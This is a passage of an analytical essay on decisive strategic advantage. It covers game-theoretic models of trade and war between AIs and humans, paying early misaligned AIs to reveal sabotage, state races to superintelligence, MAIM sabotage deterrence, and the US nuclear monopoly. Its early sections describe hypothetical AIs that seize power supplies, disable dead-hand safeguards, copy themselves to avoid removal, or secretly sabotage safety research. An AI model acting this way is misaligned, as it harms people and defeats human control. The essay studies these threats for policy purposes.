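At first people could sell AIs computers, land and electricity. Once AIs had bought what they needed, people would have only their labour to offer. Salib and Goldstein expect humans to stay better than AIs at some jobs for a while, especially delicate physical work, and then to lose that advantage. They think trade could still continue because of comparative advantage. An AI can gain by hiring a person who is worse at a job than it is if its own time is worth more elsewhere.

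One of their examples is an AI that wants only to find prime numbers and finds 20 per minute of computing. It can maintain a server with a robot, which takes six minutes of computing, while a human technician needs an hour. But the technician will do the job in return for a medical discovery that takes the AI one minute of computing. Hiring the technician saves the AI five minutes, enough to find 100 more primes. If it becomes ten times better at finding primes, those five minutes are enough to find 1,000.

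Salib and Goldstein think humans could remain useful to AIs far above human level, because an AI that gets better at what it cares about most gives up more whenever it does anything else.

The result changes if the AI instead becomes ten times better at maintenance. The job then takes only 36 seconds of computing, and finding the technician costs more than the work is worth. The technician could accept lower pay, but not less than it costs to stay alive.

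### When labour or trade is worth too little

Comparative advantage means that both sides could gain from some trade, but it does not guarantee a living wage. Horses could still pull carts after engines arrived, but few owners kept them for work once feeding them cost more than their work was worth.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails if AIs are short of a resource that people need to survive. Suppose the energy needed to support a technician who can maintain 40 servers could instead run enough chips and robots to maintain 50. The AI would then do better without the technician, and Salib and Goldstein expect it to seize the power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". An AI short of advanced chips would have less reason to do this, because people can live without such chips. Salib and Goldstein also suggest that a powerful AI might end an energy shortage by helping to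 build fusion reactors. But people also need land and water, which an AI that kept expanding could run short of.

Even productive workers are safe only if trading with them is worth more to the AI than attacking them. Suppose future trade with people is worth 30 to an AI and everything they own is worth 100. A war would destroy 20 of that and kill the workers, so winning would be worth 80. If the AI gets nothing when it loses, it does better by attacking when its chance of winning is above 37.5%. With a 95% chance of winning, trade would have to be worth more than 76 to prevent an attack. An AI that could conquer people and force them to keep working would gain even more from winning.

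The scheme therefore depends on neither side having a decisive strategic advantage. A side that was certain to win with little loss might prefer conquest to trade, even if it would choose trade over a risky and destructive war.

People could try to make victory less valuable to an AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead-hand" system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. They think this would hurt an AI much more than it would hurt people, who do most of their ordinary computing on simpler hardware. In the example above, if the system reduced the value of winning from 80 to 25, even certain victory would be worth less than trade. However, the AI would have a strong reason to disable the system before attacking, and an accident could set it off in peacetime.

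### If both sides can see the end coming

Salib and Goldstein note that the two sides in their model cooperate only if the game has no fixed number of rounds. Yet their appendix includes a worked example of a three-round game in which both sides cooperate to the end.

Each round of trade in that game is worth 4 to each side. If one side attacks, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 2. Three rounds of trade are worth 12, more than the 10 from attacking, so both sides keep trading. But they do so only because the 10 replaces everything the attacker has already earned. In reality, an AI that attacked would keep the primes it had already found, and patients who had already been cured would stay cured.

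If the 10 is added to earlier earnings instead, cooperation breaks down. In the last round, attacking brings 10 and trading brings 4, so both sides attack and get 2 each. Both sides can foresee this in the second round, so trading then is worth 6 (4 now and 2 later), while attacking is worth 10. They therefore attack in the second round and, by the same reasoning, in the first.

A known date on which an AI will gain a decisive advantage can have the same effect. Suppose each round is a year, and the AI will attack on that date and leave people with nothing. In the year before, people can get 4 by trading or 10 by attacking, so they attack. The AI expects this and attacks too. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier year, so with these payoffs both sides attack now, however distant the date.

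If a year of trade is worth 9 instead of 4, the unravelling stops early. People still attack in the last year before the AI becomes dominant, because attacking is worth 10 and peace is worth 9. But a year earlier, each side can expect 11 from peace (9 from that year's trade and 2 from the coming war), so both can wait.

Uncertainty about when the AI will become dominant also favors peace. If the chance of it happening is the same each year, and people will get nothing once it does, peace is worth one year's trade to them divided by that chance. If trade is worth 4 a year, peace is worth more than the 10 they could get by attacking as long as the chance is below 40% a year. More accurate forecasts of when the AI will become dominant could therefore make war more likely.

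### Would rights make AIs too powerful?

One objection to giving AIs legal rights is that they could use their earnings to gain power. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would at worst delay a war that was coming anyway. They also argue that rights give courts something to take away. An AI that expects deletion has little to lose by breaking a rule, but a court could fine an AI that had money or restrict its business.

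Regulators could require AIs to record how they used their computing power and to hand over copies of their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Salib and Goldstein would base penalties on how far an offence helped the AI towards unchecked power, because the offence might do no immediate harm. Offences that looked minor could therefore carry severe penalties.

The claim that rights only delay a war assumes that war is nearly certain without them. Suppose people have a 50% chance of winning a war now, and giving an AI rights creates a 30% chance that it later becomes strong enough to be sure of defeating them. If war is otherwise certain, rights raise people's chance of avoiding defeat from 50% to 70%. But if the chance of war without rights is only 40%, people already have an 80% chance of avoiding defeat, and rights reduce it to 70%.

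### More players and more choices

Salib and Goldstein treat humanity as a single player, but the first to confront a dangerous AI may be the company that built it. If the company shut the AI down, it would lose a valuable product and might lose the market to a rival. The AI, in turn, might need the company's chips and engineers. Both would therefore gain less from a successful attack than they do in Salib and Goldstein's payoff matrix.

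If the prize for attacking a passive opponent fell from 5,000 to 2,500 for both sides, each would do better to leave the other alone, provided it expected the same in return. But if only the AI's prize fell, humans would still do better to attack, whatever the AI did, and the AI would have to fight back. Lower prizes can therefore keep the peace only if each side needs the other, and the AI might stop needing humans once it found other places to run or had robots to maintain its computers.

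Each side also has options between attacking the other and ignoring it. An AI could make itself hard to remove by running services that people rely on and keeping copies of itself elsewhere. A government could give the AI more computing power in stages while people kept control of power stations and repairs. Both sides might prefer this arrangement to war, but each stage could make the AI harder to remove, so people might slowly lose control even if peace held.

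Matthew Barnett argues that AIs could compromise with people under shared laws instead of seizing power. An exceptionally skilled AI could earn enough to get what it wanted without risking a failed coup. It might also avoid setting a precedent for robbing the weak, because newer AIs could one day be stronger than it was. The argument about precedent is weaker for an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, because it could prevent anyone from building a stronger one. High wages also might not satisfy an AI that wanted resources people would not sell.

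### Paying AIs that are too weak to win

People could also make deals with AIs before the AIs are strong enough to fight. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 proposal by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, concerns misaligned AIs that secretly work against their developers but have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. The danger is that an early AI might sabotage safety research unnoticed, and its developers might then deploy a more capable misaligned successor. Redwood Research suggests paying the early AI to reveal its misalignment, report security flaws and stop the sabotage.

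The AI may not have a better option than a deal with people, who can make it an offer now. Its successor might have different goals, and the AI cannot negotiate with a model that does not exist yet. It could try to give the successor its own goals, but it would have to do this secretly, and even its developers failed to give the current AI the goals they wanted.

Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of taking control of everything and values resources in direct proportion to their quantity. If people offer it 5% of the resources and it thinks there is a 30% chance that they will keep their promise, the offer is worth 1.5% of the resources to it, so it should accept. An AI with a 50% chance of taking over should refuse the same offer.

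An AI has no legal standing to enforce such a deal. Redwood Research therefore proposes a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. Most of the payment would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept the deal. The AI could then spend the money as it wished, as long as it did no harm.

Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* quotes Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AIs at Redwood, as saying that AIs need only "act like they're able to make deals", whether or not they have inner experiences.

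### Would an AI believe the offer?

Developers control almost everything an AI sees. They can erase its memory of a negotiation and try again, and they sometimes train models to believe false information. An AI could therefore reasonably suspect that an offer was another test.

In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, Lukas Finnveden shows how much this distrust could reduce the value of an offer. Suppose people sincerely offer an AI half of all future resources. There might be a 50% chance that they would keep their promise, and the AI might halve the value of the offer again because it could not trust the evidence. The offer would then be worth 12.5% of future resources to the AI, enough to deter a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success but not one with a 15% chance. Finnveden hesitates to give away so much.

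Finnveden is more optimistic about AIs whose goals differ from one another's. They would also find it hard to trust one another's promises, so cooperating with humans might be the better choice if people made a serious effort to become trustworthy. If AIs would be content with a millionth of the universe, a formal promise might add little, because some grateful people would probably give them that much anyway.

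Redwood Research suggests that developers adopt a rule never to lie to an AI in messages containing a marker that only they can produce. They could also set money aside in advance and build a record of keeping smaller promises. Finnveden points out that small promises are easier to believe, since doing the AI a small favour may be easier than faking all the evidence for it. A promise about the distant future is harder to believe, partly because the developer might no longer have the power to keep it.

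*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete soon and verify. However, these deals appeal most to AIs with short-term goals, which Finnveden considers less likely to attempt a takeover. The deals could still be useful if they persuaded such an AI to admit that its training had failed.

Finnveden also makes a very rough estimate of how much a leading company would reduce the risk of AI takeover by promising 10% of its equity to pay AIs. If AIs often hide misaligned goals and people don't already know it, the estimated reduction is about 1.2 percentage points. It falls to about 0.14 points after allowing for the chance that these conditions don't hold, mostly because Finnveden gives hidden misalignment only a 20% chance. Someone who thought it 60% likely, and accepted the rest of the estimate, would get about 0.4 points.

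## Rival states and the race to superintelligence

A government that kept control of its AI could also hold a decisive strategic advantage. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence before anyone else. The usual argument for such a programme is that the first country to succeed will be able to dominate the rest. If so, that country's rivals, some of which have nuclear weapons, have good reason to stop it.

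### The case for racing

*The Free World Must Prevail*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 *Situational Awareness*, is the best-known statement of the dominance view. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of automated scientists and engineers, compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that speed, a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress. He compares such a lead to the US-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War, when the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000.

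Economic growth would widen the gap. Aschenbrenner thinks robots could raise growth to tens of percent a year. An economy growing at 30% a year would be almost 14 times as large after a decade, while one growing at 3% would be about a third larger.

Aschenbrenner also argues that a large lead would leave more time for safety work. A country with a two-year lead could spend six months checking that its AI was under control, but one with a two-month lead could not. He therefore wants the United States to get well ahead and then impose safety rules on everyone else. He thinks a treaty between equals is fanciful, because any government that took the danger seriously would also see how much it could gain by cheating.

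Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he hopes the coalition could turn its lead into a durable advantage and perhaps create an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had the upper hand.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the prize in this race a decisive military advantage, a narrower term than decisive strategic advantage because it covers only armed force against other states. They argue that superintelligence would provide this advantage only if military capability advanced so fast that rivals could neither keep up nor intervene, and if the new capability could defeat existing deterrents, especially nuclear weapons.

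Even then, the winner might not get everything it wanted. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* considers "wonder weapons" such as a cyberattack that completely disarms an enemy and concludes that powerful states would still face limits on turning military strength into political results.

### What nuclear weapons demand

A country has a second-strike capability if it can absorb an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. As long as it keeps that ability, a rival with far better AI cannot safely conquer it. To remove that ability, the rival would have to destroy the weapons before launch, disable the leaders and communications needed to order a launch, or stop the missiles in flight.

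An attacker would also have to destroy or intercept almost all of its rival's warheads. Suppose the rival has 1,000. If the attacker destroys 99% of them and has a 99% chance of stopping each of the ten that remain, there is still nearly a 10% chance that at least one gets through. If it destroys 95% and stops 90% of the rest, about five would get through on average. Katzke and Futerman point out that the United States might win an all-out war with China but is unwilling to risk losing even one major city.

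Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could meet this standard. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage them, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* makes a similar argument based on cost. By the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. The leading country could then build what it needed for a disarming strike faster than a weaker one could build countermeasures.

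Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. In a scenario from a paper on OpenAI's website, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, so the following decade would bring a century's worth of advances. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class nuclear submarines. Before the last one was first deployed, detection technology would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected at the end of the submarine's service life.

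Both forecasts assume a large speed-up and describe what would follow, so they don't show that one will happen. Undersea sensing also requires ships, equipment and trials at sea, which AI may not be able to speed up as much as software development.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are unsure whether AI could disarm a nuclear power. The weapons use old, simple technology and are not connected to a network, so hackers cannot attack them directly. Submarines are hard to find because they are small, the ocean is vast, and physics limits how much useful sound travels through churning seawater. The systems that transmit launch orders may be easier to attack.

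Governments would also respond to the threat. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States might let more people order a launch, so that killing the president would not prevent retaliation. Other countries might adopt "dead hand" systems that launch automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. A weak state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own soil and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. All these measures would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. A country that tried to gain a decisive advantage could therefore increase the risk of nuclear war even if it failed.

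Nobody has settled whether AI could defeat a second strike, and Goldstein and Salib ask military and AI experts to study the question together. Even if it could, an attacker would have to be confident that a plan it had never tried in full would work the first time, against an enemy that was changing its defences. That is a good reason to expect nuclear deterrence to last for at least a while after the first country reaches superintelligence.

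If deterrence survives, the leading state could still gain a great deal. Countries do not usually risk nuclear war over limited stakes, and the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib expect that a United States that lost the AI race could no longer police the world but could still defend its own territory. They think the winner might start more proxy wars because it would expect to win them.

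### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that these assumptions make racing a terrible idea.

The first danger is preventive war, as described in the bargaining model. A rival that expects a sudden and decisive loss of power has to strike "before the window closes", in the words of SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026). It would probably attack data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited.

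They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war:

- **The rival doesn't understand what superintelligence could do.** In that case it isn't racing, and there is no need to race against it.
- **The project stays secret.** This is unlikely, because it would need enormous amounts of electricity, construction and equipment.
- **The rival thinks it can win.** The race is then so close that neither side has time to be careful.

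Better security can keep a rival from stealing the technology and erasing the leader's lead, but an attack may then be the rival's only way to stop the leader.

A fourth possibility is that a rival understands the situation and expects to lose, but still holds back because it fears nuclear retaliation more than losing. Katzke and Futerman accept that full-scale retaliation would be as bad for the rival as losing the race. Their argument depends on the rival believing that a limited attack would probably stay limited. War is therefore a serious risk of racing, but far from certain.

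The second danger is losing control of the AI, which would be especially dangerous if the AI could defeat every army. Losing control would also be more likely, because a state could get that far ahead only if AI improved extremely quickly. Safety methods that worked on one version might fail on a version that arrived weeks later. Racing adds to the risk by moving people and computers from safety research to making the AI more capable.

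The third danger is to liberty at home. The project would have moved quickly and in secret, without public debate. A small group in a company, the project or a security agency would control something more powerful than the rest of the country, and could use it to stage a coup. The United States might therefore lose its democracy even if it beat an authoritarian rival.

A state has to avoid all three dangers to benefit from winning. If it had an 80% chance of avoiding each one, independently of the others, it would have only a 51% chance of avoiding them all.

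Still, a dangerous race can look better than letting someone else win. Katzke and Futerman describe a US government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the US does not. If the government considers those outcomes equally bad, it will build superintelligence. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10% could change that decision.

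### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman argue that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. They illustrate it with these payoffs, shown here for one state:

| | Other state holds back | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If q is the probability that the other state holds back, restraint is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Restraint is better when q is above 1/9 (about 11%). This is why Katzke and Futerman think even imperfect checks on a treaty could be enough.

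But the low threshold comes mainly from the assumption that winning alone is worth only 2. A government that felt confident of controlling both the AI and its own security services might value it at 9, and would hold back only if it were more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back too. If it valued winning alone at more than 10, it would race whatever its rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner therefore disagrees with Katzke and Futerman mostly about how good winning would be.

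In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the risks, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because the winner may not get a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

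On those numbers alone, though, racing is still the safer choice. If the rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back, so a state with any doubt about its rival would race.

Their case depends on the argument that a state's choice affects its rival's. Suppose the rival has an 80% chance of holding back if this state does, but only a 20% chance if this state races. Restraint then has an expected value of 2.4, and racing 1.4. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think that a race to AGI had begun, partly because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and talent still moved between leading labs and countries. A government that raced because it feared a race might start one. The argument works best over several years, when each side has time to see what the other is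 doing and respond, and would be weaker in a final dash lasting a few weeks.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some writers accept that superintelligence could be decisive but want to prevent any state from getting it alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect a major power to sabotage any project that threatens to give a rival lasting dominance. If every government expects this, none has much reason to start such a project.

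A state might escalate its response in steps, starting with covert sabotage, moving on to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally threatening targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss these steps in advance, build data centres away from cities, and allow some inspection of one another's work.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, however, states sabotage a rival's project before the rival has its weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM therefore needs neither a secure second strike nor certainty about who carried out an attack. States do need to notice a dangerous project in time.

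In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could reliably track a rival's progress towards superintelligence. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a breakthrough might come from a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost much less than its US competitors. Progress might also be too fast for spies to follow, or spread over too many laboratories. Spying can also raise tensions, because states can use the same methods to monitor a rival's research or to steal it.

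A state could miss a real threat or attack a harmless project. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that intelligence agencies would raise the alarm 90% of the time if it was and 10% of the time if it wasn't. An alarm would then have only about a 32% chance of being correct. Leaders would have to decide whether to bomb a data centre even though the rival probably wasn't close to superintelligence.

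Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would cause the same trouble in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least encourages inspections. They add that the largest data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily. These are fair reasons to prefer MAIM to an uncontrolled race, but they don't make the alarms more accurate. *Refining MAIM*, a MIRI essay that does not represent the whole institute's views, finds the argument about inspections circular. States are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but they cannot make a precise threat until they can see what the rival is doing.

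### Where to draw the line

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger, because a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI development has no such trigger, because a country could move towards superintelligence in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing a line at "intelligence recursion", when AIs carry out AI research with full autonomy rather than assisting human researchers. In practice, assistance could turn into full autonomy so gradually that nobody could tell when it began. According to the MIRI essay, developers can get closer to automated research without aiming for it, since a model that is better at programming will probably also be better at building AI.

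They also disagree about how much time rivals would have to react. David Abecassis argues that recursion could finish in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months or years, which would leave time for sabotage.

Some argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that the US might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never specified how destructive it would have to be, yet no country has taken down the US power grid. But everybody would notice a national blackout, while a laboratory that went from automating 90% of its research to automating all of it might look the same from outside.

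The MIRI essay recommends drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which other countries could monitor more easily. But this would prevent or delay some useful AI as well as the dangerous kind.

### Would sabotage be enough?

A damaged AI project can start again from a saved copy. According to the MIRI essay, even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If an AI project lost 11% of its computing power and slowed in proportion, twelve months of work would take about thirteen and a half.

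Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it might as well try. To deter a determined state, its rivals would have to threaten something it values more than the project, which makes a wider war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a state keeps pursuing superintelligence. Sabotage would slow the state down, force it to spend money on protection, and push it towards less dangerous methods. If it ignored repeated warnings, others would know what it intended. This is a more modest claim than saying that MAIM would prevent superintelligence altogether.

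Delay could still matter a lot for decisive advantage, which depends on the gap between countries. If the leader is three months ahead and sabotage sets it back four months, it loses its lead. The same delay would do much less to stop an AI from escaping human control, since the project might reach the same dangerous point four months later.

Sabotage could also start the war it was meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a serious cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could also reject MAIM, protect and conceal its data centres, and promise massive retaliation against any attacker. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits.

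Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the aggressor is the state that seeks total dominance, and that sabotage against it is self-defence. They expect governments to adopt this view as they learn what superintelligence could do. Until then, a government that bombed a data centre would have trouble persuading others that it had acted in self-defence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that MAIM would also weaken over time. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do the same work with smaller, less visible data centres. Stronger defences might rule out quiet sabotage and leave missiles as the only option. Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a way to gain some years to build a more reliable verification system. It seems more convincing as a temporary measure of this kind than as a permanent balance of power.

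### If the lead is not decisive

All these arguments change if superintelligence doesn't bring dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbered levels of AI capability. An AI at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15 but still have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. To gain such an advantage, a country would have to get many levels ahead, and its rivals could copy its methods, steal its models or attack its data centres before then.

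An intelligence explosion might produce a gap that large. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it would also make losing control of the AI more likely, in which case no government would hold the advantage. Parity maintained by theft and attack would not be reassuring either, because a world in which everybody keeps sabotaging the leader could be very dangerous.

Three reports from 2026 make a less alarming case. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces the steps between better AI and victory. The AI has to provide a specific advantage, and leaders need a plan for using it to get what they want while an opponent tries to stop them. Lohn expects AI to be decisive in some applications, but not many, because of bottlenecks elsewhere, enemy countermeasures and leads that may be small and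 brief. For instance, AI that located every enemy tank would be of limited use to an army with too few missiles.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), similarly finds that building AGI would not automatically give the United States or China geopolitical dominance. The AI would also have to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. CNAS considers AGI's effects on economic growth, the spread of information, military capabilities and politics, as well as the chance that its owner loses control of it. It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not yet the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley.

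*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, advises the US military to use AI to take advantage of mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", which means letting junior commanders decide how to carry out their orders. Deception and resilience are most useful against an enemy that can still find and harm its opponent, so this is advice for a contest between capable opponents. Deception could also help a weaker country hide its forces from better sensors.

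These reports usefully correct the idea that the first country to reach some threshold in AI wins everything. But they don't refute Aschenbrenner, because they are largely about less capable AI. CNAS defines AGI as roughly human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, whereas Aschenbrenner's argument depends on vast numbers of AIs that are much smarter than people. Human-level AI could take years to change the balance of power and still lead to smarter AI that changes it quickly.

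### Four policies

| What a government believes | Policy this supports | Main proponents |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is decisive, and the winner can control it | Race | Situational Awareness |
| It is decisive, but rivals can detect and sabotage a project | Deter | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| It is decisive, but dangerous even for the winner | Agree not to build it | Katzke and Futerman |
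| Its effect on power is uncertain or limited | Keep options open | CNAS |

The case for racing depends on the most assumptions. The lead must be large, safe to use and sufficient to defeat nuclear retaliation, and rivals must not prevent it. Bill Drexel supports a large American lead for a different reason. In an earlier report from the same think tank (CNAS, 2025), he argues that even near-equal capabilities would be hazardous because the United States and China would lower their standards to compete. He therefore recommends "decisive technical superiority" over China, and he considers cooperation unlikely. But a government can try to stay ahead in AI generally without rushing to build superintelligence, a distinction that Katzke and Futerman also make.

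An agreement depends heavily on whether states can check that others are keeping it. Inspectors need enough access to detect cheating, but too much may reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence avoids the worst of this problem, because a project would need huge data centres that satellites could see and no country's economy would yet depend on it. They concede that control would become harder if developers could spread the work across many sites.

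The MIRI essay's point about general-purpose models raises a more immediate difficulty. If the model that writes a company's software can also design its own successor, inspectors can't easily tell an ordinary business from a bid for dominance. A workable treaty might have to limit all of the largest AI projects, which would require countries to give up more and give them more reason to refuse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that governments could start with smaller steps, such as compulsory safety tests and joint work on preventing misuse. These steps would be worthwhile even if no lead turned out to be decisive.

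CNAS's 2026 recommendations are designed for a government that doesn't know which of these beliefs is right. They include talks with China, better tracking of progress towards AGI, and exercises to test when the United States might intervene to stop a Chinese project. CNAS also advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Better tracking is overdue, since SLDinfo finds no established measures of national AI capacity comparable to those for nuclear stockpiles.

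Some of these options conflict. Chinese officials who learned of American plans to steal or disable their AI would have less reason to open their laboratories to inspectors. The two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, so the American government may have to negotiate limits on AI while rehearsing an attack on China's AI.

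## Historical cases of large power gaps

Nobody has seen a country or an AI use superintelligence to dominate the world, so people who argue about whether it could happen often turn to history. The example they cite most is the American nuclear monopoly from August 1945 to August 1949, when the United States had the most destructive weapon ever built and the Soviet Union had none.

### The monopoly in numbers

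The monopoly was weaker than it sounds because the United States had very few bombs. The official totals below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures that follow the same pattern.

| Year | Official total | Built that year | Gartner's total |
|---|---|---|---|
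| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 369 |

Planners thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). On either set of figures, the stockpile did not pass 400 until 1951, two years after the first Soviet test. The armed forces also had too few trained teams to assemble the bombs they had. Someone in the room thought President Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947.

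In 1949, hardly anyone knew how many atomic bombs the United States had. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (Federation of American Scientists, 2010) describes a speech that year in which Senator Brien McMahon complained that only a few officials and senior officers could say whether the country had five bombs or five hundred. Most people who urged or feared an atomic war were therefore guessing how it would go.

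The United States would have had difficulty delivering its atomic bombs in the late 1940s. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) that assembling one bomb took 39 men about two days. Until the end of 1948, only about 30 aircraft could carry the bombs, all based in New Mexico. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, had custody of the bombs. In 1948 military leaders told Truman that storing some of them in Britain would save ten days in an emergency.

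### What an attack would have achieved

In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense asked for an assessment of the planned atomic attack on the Soviet Union, which was to strike 70 urban areas in about 30 days. Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949) assumed in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* that all the bombs would reach their targets, but they still did not expect the attack to win the war.

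The 1949 Harmon Report estimated that the planned US atomic offensive against the Soviet Union would kill up to 2.7 million people and temporarily reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. It predicted that the attack would not make the Soviet government surrender and would make most Soviet people more willing to fight. It also predicted that the Soviet army could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although fuel shortages would weaken it later.

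Harmon and colleagues still wanted the United States to use the bomb early in any war, because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly. They saw it as a great help to the other armed forces, which would still have to defeat the Soviet Union.

A participant in Grace's reading group suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly building more. This is unlikely, since the country built only 11 bombs in 1946 and 1947 combined. Another participant replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. The plan would have been more practical in 1949, when the United States built 123 bombs, but its nuclear monopoly was over by the end of that summer.

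### Why there was no preventive war

Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had an atomic bomb, or before it had many. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) connects this idea to theories of air power, which held that no defence could stop every bomber. It therefore seemed logical to destroy the enemy's bombers first. Support for preventive war was widespread in the military, but military leaders usually hinted at it instead of arguing for it openly.

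American officials who spoke openly about starting a war got into trouble. In August 1950 the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the government disowned the speech. The following month, the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, for saying that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week if ordered to.

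NSC-68, a secret policy paper from April 1950, rejected a preventive war against the Soviet Union because a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and probably wouldn't work. According to the paper, an atomic attack alone probably would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and Soviet forces could still take most or all of Europe and Asia.

Truman's record shows a deep reluctance to use the bomb at all, which is slightly different from a considered decision against preventive war. In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein (2025) describes a July 1948 meeting, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, at which the Secretary of Defense asked for military custody of the bombs. Truman said the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people, and two days later he told his cabinet that he had refused the request. But that September he assured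 military leaders that he would use the bomb if he had to.

That reluctance seems to have come from experience. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* summarises Wellerstein's argument that Truman probably thought Hiroshima was a military target and did not expect the second bombing so soon, if at all. The day after Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more bombs be dropped without his approval. A president who had never given such orders, or who had left the decision to the military, might have behaved differently.

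### Was it a decisive advantage?

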